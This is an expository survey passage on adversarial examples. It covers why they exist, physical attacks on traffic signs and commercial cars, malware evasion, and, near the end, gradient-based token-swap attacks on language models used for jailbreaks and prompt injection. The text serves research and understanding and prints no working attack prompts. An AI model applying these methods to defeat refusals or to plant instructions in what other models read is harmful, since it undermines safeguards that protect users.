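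Schmidt and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks on subsets of real datasets. Reaching a given accuracy under PGD took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Building thresholds into the network sharply reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. Later researchers made gains on CIFAR-10 by training with extra and generated images, which also fits the prediction that robust learning needs more data.

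## Experiments on why adversarial examples exist

The theorems in the previous section show how adversarial examples can arise in artificial data. Finding out why they arise in trained networks takes experiments, which researchers have used to test several explanations. One is that networks are too linear. Another is that images contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. A more recent one is that networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions.

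### How linear networks are around a picture

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line through image space, each output consists of straight segments that meet where a ReLU switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) gave an algorithm that finds every segment, and applied it to the line from a test image to an FGSM version that the network labels differently.

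If the network were strictly linear over that distance, the line would be a single segment, but it had many. In one set of results for ordinary networks, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The lower quartile was 0.99, so at least a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more segments per unit of length than the random lines.

Counting segments is a crude test of linearity because neighbouring segments can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradient on each later segment, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

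That conclusion is a little too strong, because FGSM can work even if part of the gradient changes. Suppose a model has two inputs, and its gradient is (1, 0) at the original point and (1, 2.5) a little further on. The difference is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, an error of 250%, but an attacker who raises only the first input still increases the loss at the predicted rate. In an image with thousands of values, much of the change in the gradient could lie in directions that the attack doesn't use.

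Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks had up to five times fewer linear segments than ordinary ones for the same change in input, which means they were more linear. This is a more serious problem for the linearity explanation, under which robust networks should be less linear. The result fits catastrophic overfitting, in which the loss becomes more curved as robustness collapses. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether the flatter shape makes a network robust, robust training happens to flatten it, or something else causes both. Thermometer encoding, an attempt to make networks less linear, also gave no real protection.

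The part of the explanation that survives is that many small changes add up, which accounts for the weakness of random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of deep networks, describes the same contrast: the boundary between two classes is very close to almost any picture in some directions, but relatively far away in most random ones. The adding up of small changes doesn't explain why training makes networks so sensitive to those few directions.

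### Learning from mislabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the directions carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any number computed from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Taken together, the weak features in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues are an example of a useful non-robust feature.

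To test whether real pictures contain such features, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training pictures.
2. Give each picture a target class, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the picture to its target class.
4. Label the altered picture with the target class and discard the correct label.
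5. Train a new network, in the ordinary way, on these pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on clean pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine larger ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
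| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more convincing result. Under this rule every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set has the label "frog", and the pictures labelled "dog" all show deer. A network that learned from the visible animals would call a clean dog a frog, and would get almost every test picture wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something about dogs from deer that PGD had altered. (The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes and always answering "dog" would score about 58%.)

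Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each training picture, they started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted it until it produced the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The resulting set should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD with an ℓ2 limit.

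| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.25 | PGD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed pictures thus produced a partly robust network. The researchers checked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the Carlini and Wagner loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. The result rules out the idea that ordinary training produces fragile networks whatever the data. It doesn't offer an easy defence, because building the pictures requires a network that is already robust, and the new network lacked most of that robustness at the larger perturbation budget.

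The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile features belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures they had made with one network. Adversarial examples from that network more often fooled the architectures that were more accurate on clean pictures. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but this pattern would be unexpected if transfer were a coincidence.

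### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019, several with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the attacks might have added faint versions of visible features to the pictures. He trained a linear classifier on the attacked pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Visible features therefore explain at least some of the 63.3% accuracy reported for random targets, which weakens that result. With fixed targets, the classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, which supports the fixed-target result.

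*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when they have not been adversarially altered. Wallace trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, until it was 63.1% accurate on test pictures. He then used it to relabel the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of MNIST digits.

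Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. If it calls a horse on a green background a frog, a new network trained on that picture with that label can learn to associate green with frogs. On this reading, the relabelling experiment copies the first network's knowledge into the second. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts much of this, but points out that copied features can help on clean pictures only if they were already useful. That seems right, though Wallace's results show that the new network's accuracy measures the first network's features and may miss other patterns in the data.

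*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the most damaging reply to a simple reading of the paper's title. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step moved one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. The resulting examples fooled the first network almost every time, but rarely fooled a newly trained one. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples. The last two columns of the table describe a network trained on the attacked pictures. "Shifted labels" means that the network gave a clean picture the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects.

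| Attack | Fools the first network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on the non-transferring examples, the new network learned almost nothing from the attack's changes and followed the visible objects instead. So a network has adversarial examples that carry no information another network can use, and these are not hard to find deliberately. The PGD rows also qualify the original result. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the attack's changes, whereas Engstrom and colleagues report that networks in their fixed-rule experiment followed the changes more often. Which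 kind of feature a network relies on more may depend on the norm, the budget and the architecture.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer residual network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then made it misclassify almost every test picture. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Longer training made it fragile because the network bent its decision boundary around the wrongly labelled pictures, so overfitting alone can cause adversarial examples.

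Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing flaws in networks will not remove those. They also noted that the non-transferring examples fit their account of transfer, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool it. Together, the experiments make a good case that PGD's examples on ordinary image classifiers owe much of their effect, and most of their ability to transfer, to patterns that actually predict the class.

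The definition of a non-robust feature is more open to question than the experiments. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for such features in a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs. None of the basic patterns he tested was both clearly useful and fragile, but he constructed a feature that was both by adding together many weak, fragile patterns, much as in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues. He constructed another by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The definition counts this mixture as a useful non-robust feature, even though an attacker can disturb only the useless part.

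Ilyas and colleagues conceded the flaw but argued that their fixed-rule result excludes mixtures of this kind. With such a mixture, an attack would alter only the useless part and leave the useful part pointing to the original class, so a new network would learn to link the useful part to the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as the ordinary contents of a picture, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This is a stricter standard than passing one classification test on the labels that the features were selected to predict.

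### Superposition

Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. An active feature then produces a faint false signal in the others. The network can suppress these signals with thresholds, as long as only a few features are active at once.

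An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 equally strong features, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Any two then overlap by about 0.2 on average, ignoring sign, so a feature with strength 1 adds a false signal of about 0.2 to another feature. If the attacker changes each of the 99 other features by 0.05, choosing the sign that pushes the target feature up, the total push is about 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1, although the change has an ℓ2 length of only about 0.5. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would raise it by only 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same adding-up of small changes, but here the weights are the overlaps between features.

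Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, linked this interference to adversarial examples in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reproduced the result. Their networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct the inputs. In such a model, researchers can measure superposition exactly, as the number of features stored per dimension, and control it by changing how often each feature is absent. With the attack Elhage's group used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

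Gorton and Lewis then tried a more standard attack, a single gradient step with an ℓ2 length of 10% of the average input, on 30 networks with different amounts of superposition. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they trained the networks on attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one.

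Robust networks often withstood the attack better than their level of superposition would predict, so other factors must matter too. The networks also reconstruct numbers rather than classify images, and an attack with one gradient step may understate how vulnerable some of them are. Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the comparison against their hypothesis, and the adversarial training experiments, which vary superposition while keeping the inputs the same, also support it.

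The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody has a way to measure superposition in an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders on 18-layer ImageNet classifiers that another group had trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to reconstruct a classifier's internal values from a few active features, chosen from a large learned set. The reconstruction should get worse as more features overlap. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the internal values of the more robust classifiers more accurately.

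They saw no other likely reason for this result, but the previous explanation could also account for it. A robust classifier that has stopped using fragile features has fewer features to store, so its internal values would be easier to reconstruct even if superposition did not cause the ordinary classifier's vulnerability.

Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the ordinary classifier, an average of 126 features were active for clean pictures, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. The superposition explanation predicts the increase under PGD. The FGSM figure is harder to explain, because FGSM usually changes an ordinary network's label too. If it did so here, an attack can succeed with almost no increase in active features at that stage. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't vary superposition in a real classifier and measure the effect on robustness,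 so how much it contributes to adversarial vulnerability remains unknown.

### What people see in attacked pictures

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but experiments on human vision suggest that this is only partly true. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed the label that a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their guesses were correct well above chance. But a person can guess the computer's label by looking for odd patterns, without making the same mistake.

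Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested what people reported seeing. They designed changes to pictures that would fool several networks at once, showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second, and asked viewers to choose between two classes. The changes made viewers more likely to choose the class the attack targeted. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but should destroy its meaning. The upside-down pattern misled viewers less, so a loss of picture quality alone does not explain the effect.

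In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had moved towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

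These effects are far weaker than the effects on networks. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can reveal a slight preference even in someone who would name the object correctly in both. Still, a quirk of one network's weights should not influence people at all, so the results favour the view that some attacks change real patterns in the pictures. This view also fits the finding that people mislabel some pictures altered to fool a robust network.

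### Which observations would separate the explanations

The explanations are largely compatible. Images may contain fragile patterns that predict the class, a network may store those patterns in overlapping directions, and an attack may work by adding up many small effects across them. But the explanations differ on which change to the data or the network would remove the vulnerability.

If useful but fragile patterns are the main cause, a network with no superposition should still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because it would still rely on those patterns. If superposition is the main cause, separating the features should make a network more robust without changing its training data or losing much clean accuracy. Testing these predictions requires a way to control superposition in a real classifier. A rougher test is already possible: train narrow and wide networks on the filtered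 training set of Ilyas and colleagues, and check whether the narrow ones, which have less room for the same features, are less robust.

The examples that don't transfer could also help. Two networks that learn the same features may still arrange them differently, so an attack that exploits accidental overlaps between features in one network should often fail on the other. If Nakkiran's examples work this way, they should activate many unrelated features in the network they fool and few in a new one. If they come from overfitting, as in his black and white pictures, they should become rarer when the labels are cleaner or training stops earlier.

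The cause of adversarial examples affects whether a larger network can recover what it loses by becoming robust. Superposition lets a small network imitate a larger one, so Gorton and Lewis expect a network to lose capacity without it, though a developer could in principle restore that capacity by adding units. But more units can't restore accuracy that depends on patterns an attacker can reverse. The small gains from larger networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are mild evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, although a larger network may use the extra capacity to store more features.

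## Physical objects and systems in use

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker changed the network's input values directly. Someone attacking a car can change only objects in the street, which the car's camera captures from distances and angles the attacker doesn't control. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and showed that a classifier could still misclassify them. But they took only one close-up photograph of each image, whereas a car's camera photographs a road sign many times as the car approaches.

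### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for one set of changes to a stop sign that would make a classifier misclassify it from many viewpoints. They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN sorts US road signs into 17 types and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN sorts German road signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate.

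Their algorithm, which needs the classifier's weights, minimises

λ · (size of the change) + (printing penalty) + (average loss for the target label over many views)

A mask confines the change to chosen patches of the sign, and the constant λ sets how much weight the size of the change gets. The printing penalty rises for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The views combine real photographs, taken at different distances and angles, with digitally cropped, brightened and distorted versions. Averaging over these views works in the same way as expectation over transformation. The algorithm doesn't limit the change to a small ε, and the stickers are easy to see. The attacker relies on people taking them for graffiti.

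For the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. For the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier reported the speed limit sign the attacker had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
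|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure for the stationary tests comes from only 15 photographs. The graffiti stickers failed five times, four of them at 5 feet, and worked every time from 15 feet outwards. A bigger limitation is that Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and a wrong label, chosen or not, 90% and 100% of the time respectively.

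### Classifiers and detectors

A car needs a detector, which finds each sign in a whole street scene, draws a box around it and labels it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attacked the popular detector YOLO. They altered pictures of stop signs with FGSM and two stronger methods, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints. With FGSM, they changed pixel values by up to 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

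Lu and colleagues found that, at half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of clean stop-sign prints and 29% of those altered with the basic iterative method. At one and a half metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones. Because YOLO was already missing most of the clean signs at that distance, the small difference may not mean that the attack had stopped working. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely misread the prints. In one case it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

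These attacks were weak for this purpose because each was computed for a single view, with no averaging over distances or angles. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that much of their method's optimization targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. The experiment shows that ordinary digital attacks weaken with distance, but it does not show whether an attack designed for changing views would weaken too.

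A few months later the same group ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from Eykholt's group. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). They argued that cropping the signs by hand removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so a pattern must also work when shifted or rescaled within the box. The stickers were also at a disadvantage because Eykholt's group had computed them for different networks, so they had to transfer.

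By December 2017, three members of the group had fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, although the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Eykholt's group also adapted its algorithm to detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that a poster hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, while stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%. These rates count every frame without a detection, including any in which YOLO would have missed a clean sign.

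### Tests on commercial cars

Fooling YOLO on a researcher's laptop does not show that an attack would work on a commercial product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, in a real car under normal driving conditions and without access to the model. For several years, tests on commercial systems each covered only one car model.

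Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four unnamed car models from leading US brands. They computed stickers on publicly available models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars, aiming to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the gap, because on the original academic models the team's versions matched or exceeded the published rates in two cases and fell three percentage points short in the third.

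Part of the explanation seems to be that the cars' systems store the type and position of each detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the system could detect it. If a sticker works 90% of the time and the system has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden on only 12% of approaches. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one success is enough. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that works 10% of the time would register on 88% of approaches. Real frames are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the stored detections, the published success rates of some attacks fell from 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

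The memory was presumably not designed as a defence, and only the manufacturers know how it works in detail. The two combinations that always succeeded show that a commercial system can be completely vulnerable to a published attack. An attacker who owns the same model of car could keep trying stickers until one works.

### Striped patterns and depth

Some physical weaknesses involve no gradient at all. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The further away an object is, the less its position shifts between the two views:

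distance = (focal length × gap between the lenses) / shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two views. If the obstacle carries stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one view with its neighbour in the other. It then calculates a shift of 18 or 6 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 6.7 or 20 metres.

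The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They tested in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility. In one driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system estimated that part of the pattern was close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates and does not separate the simulated results from the physical ones, so it is hard to tell how often this would happen on a road. The full study is due to appear at a security conference in November 2026.

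Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Adversarial training within a small ε would not address this, because the stripes are large and visible and the fault lies in how the system matches the two views. Her team instead changed the algorithms to recognise repeated patterns.

### Malware has to keep running

After an attacker alters a malware file, it must still run and do what it did before. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, identify this requirement as the main difference from image attacks. An attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a picture, but changing one byte of a program by the smallest possible amount can turn an instruction into a different one and stop the program from working. Adding thousands of bytes that never run, however, may leave the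 program's behavior unchanged. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows some changes that break the program and forbids others that don't affect what it does.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two attacks on a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with an 18-layer residual network. The detector is retrained every month to keep up with new malware. The first attack was PGD on the image, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 and full access to the weights. The altered image did not have to correspond to a working program. The second was MalGuise, which rearranges the program's internal structure without changing its behaviour. It could enlarge the file by at most 5% and used only the detector's score to choose among the changes.

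PGD got every sample past the undefended detector, while MalGuise got 13% past it on average. The same MalGuise code got more than 90% past an older network that reads raw bytes, so the low figure is due more to this detector than to a fault in the attack. Li and colleagues think the residual network responds weakly to small, scattered changes. They attacked only malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught, which probably made the samples harder than average to disguise.

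Training the detector on attacked samples protected it against the attack used in training, but not reliably against the other attack. The best version trained on PGD examples at 2/255 reduced PGD's success at that budget to 3.2%, and training on recent malware altered by MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success to 5.1%. However, PGD still evaded the MalGuise-trained detectors 100% of the time, and the PGD-trained detectors were mostly no better against MalGuise than the undefended one. The PGD-trained detector's robust accuracy would therefore have been almost irrelevant to a company defending against working malware.

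### What real attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and industry practitioners, argue in the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

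Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small set of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

A 2021 contest challenged teams to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal may care more about how long it takes.

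Deployed systems also give attackers less access and feedback than laboratory models do. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the first layers block mass attacks such as repeated queries. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the detector responds with a delay, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered the response. The query attacks described earlier need thousands of quick answers about a single input.

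Researchers have fooled commercial cars with computed patterns, but the published searches reviewed here found no documented case of a hostile attacker using gradient-computed examples against a system in use. More recent papers have not reported one either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese rather than a new search, so it adds little independent support.

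The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that they are rare if an attack would be likely to be recognised and reported. If 100 attacks had taken place and each had a 1% chance of being recognised and reported, there would be a 37% chance of no reports at all. With a 5% chance for each attack, that would fall to 0.6%. Crash investigators could find a sticker on a stop sign, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare. It is weaker evidence for malicious files, because a file that evades a detector may never be examined, and an examiner who did find it might not be able to tell how its author had chosen the changes.

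The phishing data have a more specific gap, because Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. Gradient attacks often make a network confident in the wrong answer, and a page that the detector confidently accepted would not have been among the 9,000. The paper's title therefore goes further than the evidence, and the researchers concede at the end of their conference slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". They have better evidence for the other half of their argument, that simple methods still work and so most attackers have little reason to use anything more elaborate. That could change if defenders blocked the simple methods.

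### The dispute over small changes

Four years earlier, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow (who had introduced FGSM) and colleagues had made a related criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that most defence papers study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem, because they assume that the attacker starts with a given picture and may change it only slightly.

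The main example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to avoid an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. People do evade such filters, commonly by cropping the video or filming a television screen. A filter that withstood every change of up to 8/255 per pixel would still have to handle cropping and filmed screens. In other cases the attacker can also choose the starting input, and the result only has to look unsuspicious or, if it is a malicious program, work.

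Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example where those rules apply. They didn't object to studying small changes for other reasons. They wrote that errors found by an adversary "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible" (quoted by Boing Boing, 2019). On this view, the experiments on mislabelled attacks and robust features are justified even without a realistic attacker, because they show what networks have learned.

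There is also a security argument for gradient attacks that nobody expects criminals to copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and suggests that a real attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. If so, the gradient mainly helps the researcher find sooner the weaknesses that an attacker could also find given enough time. This argument holds only if the attacker could make the same changes as the researcher, which is true of changes to a working file but not of PGD on an image of the file.

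The malware results of Li and colleagues are some evidence against the claim by Carlini and colleagues that failure under tiny changes almost guarantees failure under realistic ones. Li and colleagues' MalGuise-trained detector failed completely under PGD at 2/255, yet the realistic attack succeeded against it only about 5% of the time. But that figure comes from one attack with a fixed search budget, and the detector could be much more vulnerable than it suggests. An attack designed for that detector, and limited to programs that still run, would test the claim better than either attack they tried.

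## Gradient attacks on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors, just as it does with respect to pixel values. But an attacker who can only type text can't follow the gradient in small steps. A pixel value can go from 100 to 101, whereas the embedding of "good" can only be replaced with the embedding of another token, which may be far away.

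*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes a second difficulty, the lack of a good measure of distance between texts. A change of up to 8/255 per pixel leaves the content of most pictures intact. In a film review, changing "good" to "bad" alters one word and reverses the meaning, while several typing errors may not affect it. Limiting the number of changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

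Someone attacking an image classifier may be satisfied with any wrong label, but someone attacking a chatbot usually wants a particular output. In a jailbreak, a user tries to defeat the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The attacker can still use a gradient, by lowering the loss on the text they want instead of raising the loss on the correct label. A jailbreak doesn't need to look innocent, because the attacker is the one typing it, so there may be no limit on the size of the change.

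### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate what would happen if one token replaced another. Take a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. If the attacker replaces a token whose embedding is e with one whose embedding is e′, the approximation behind FGSM gives

L(after the swap) ≈ L + (e′ − e) · ∇L

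where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. One pass forward and one pass back give the gradient at every position in the review. With 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is enough to estimate about 600,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise take its own run of the classifier.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "the plot is dull" as negative. The word "dull" has the two-entry embedding (0.9, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss there is (−1, 0.5). Replacing "dull" with "slow", at (0.7, 0.2), changes the embedding by (−0.2, 0.1), which would raise the loss by an estimated 0.25. Replacing it with "quiet", at (0.1, 0.5), would raise the loss by an estimated 1.0, four times as much.

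The estimate assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the new word. If the true rise is r − r², where r is the estimated rise, "slow" raises the loss by 0.19 and "quiet" doesn't raise it. The loss is highest at r = 0.5, but the attacker can't stop there, as PGD could, unless some word has an embedding at that point.

Later attacks therefore use the estimate only to shortlist tokens. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) takes the 50 most promising tokens, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) does the same because the approximation "may be loose".

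Ebrahimi and colleagues had the most success when they changed single characters. They attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics, changing at most 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the articles, they made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. People sorted the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49%.

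Swapping whole words was much harder. To preserve the meaning of film reviews, the researchers allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common words such as "the" alone. They found 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review changed the label.

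The 2% result depends as much on the strict rules as on the classifier. The gradient attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* reduced one text model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. The paper reports that the altered texts stayed closer to the original meaning than those from an earlier attack.

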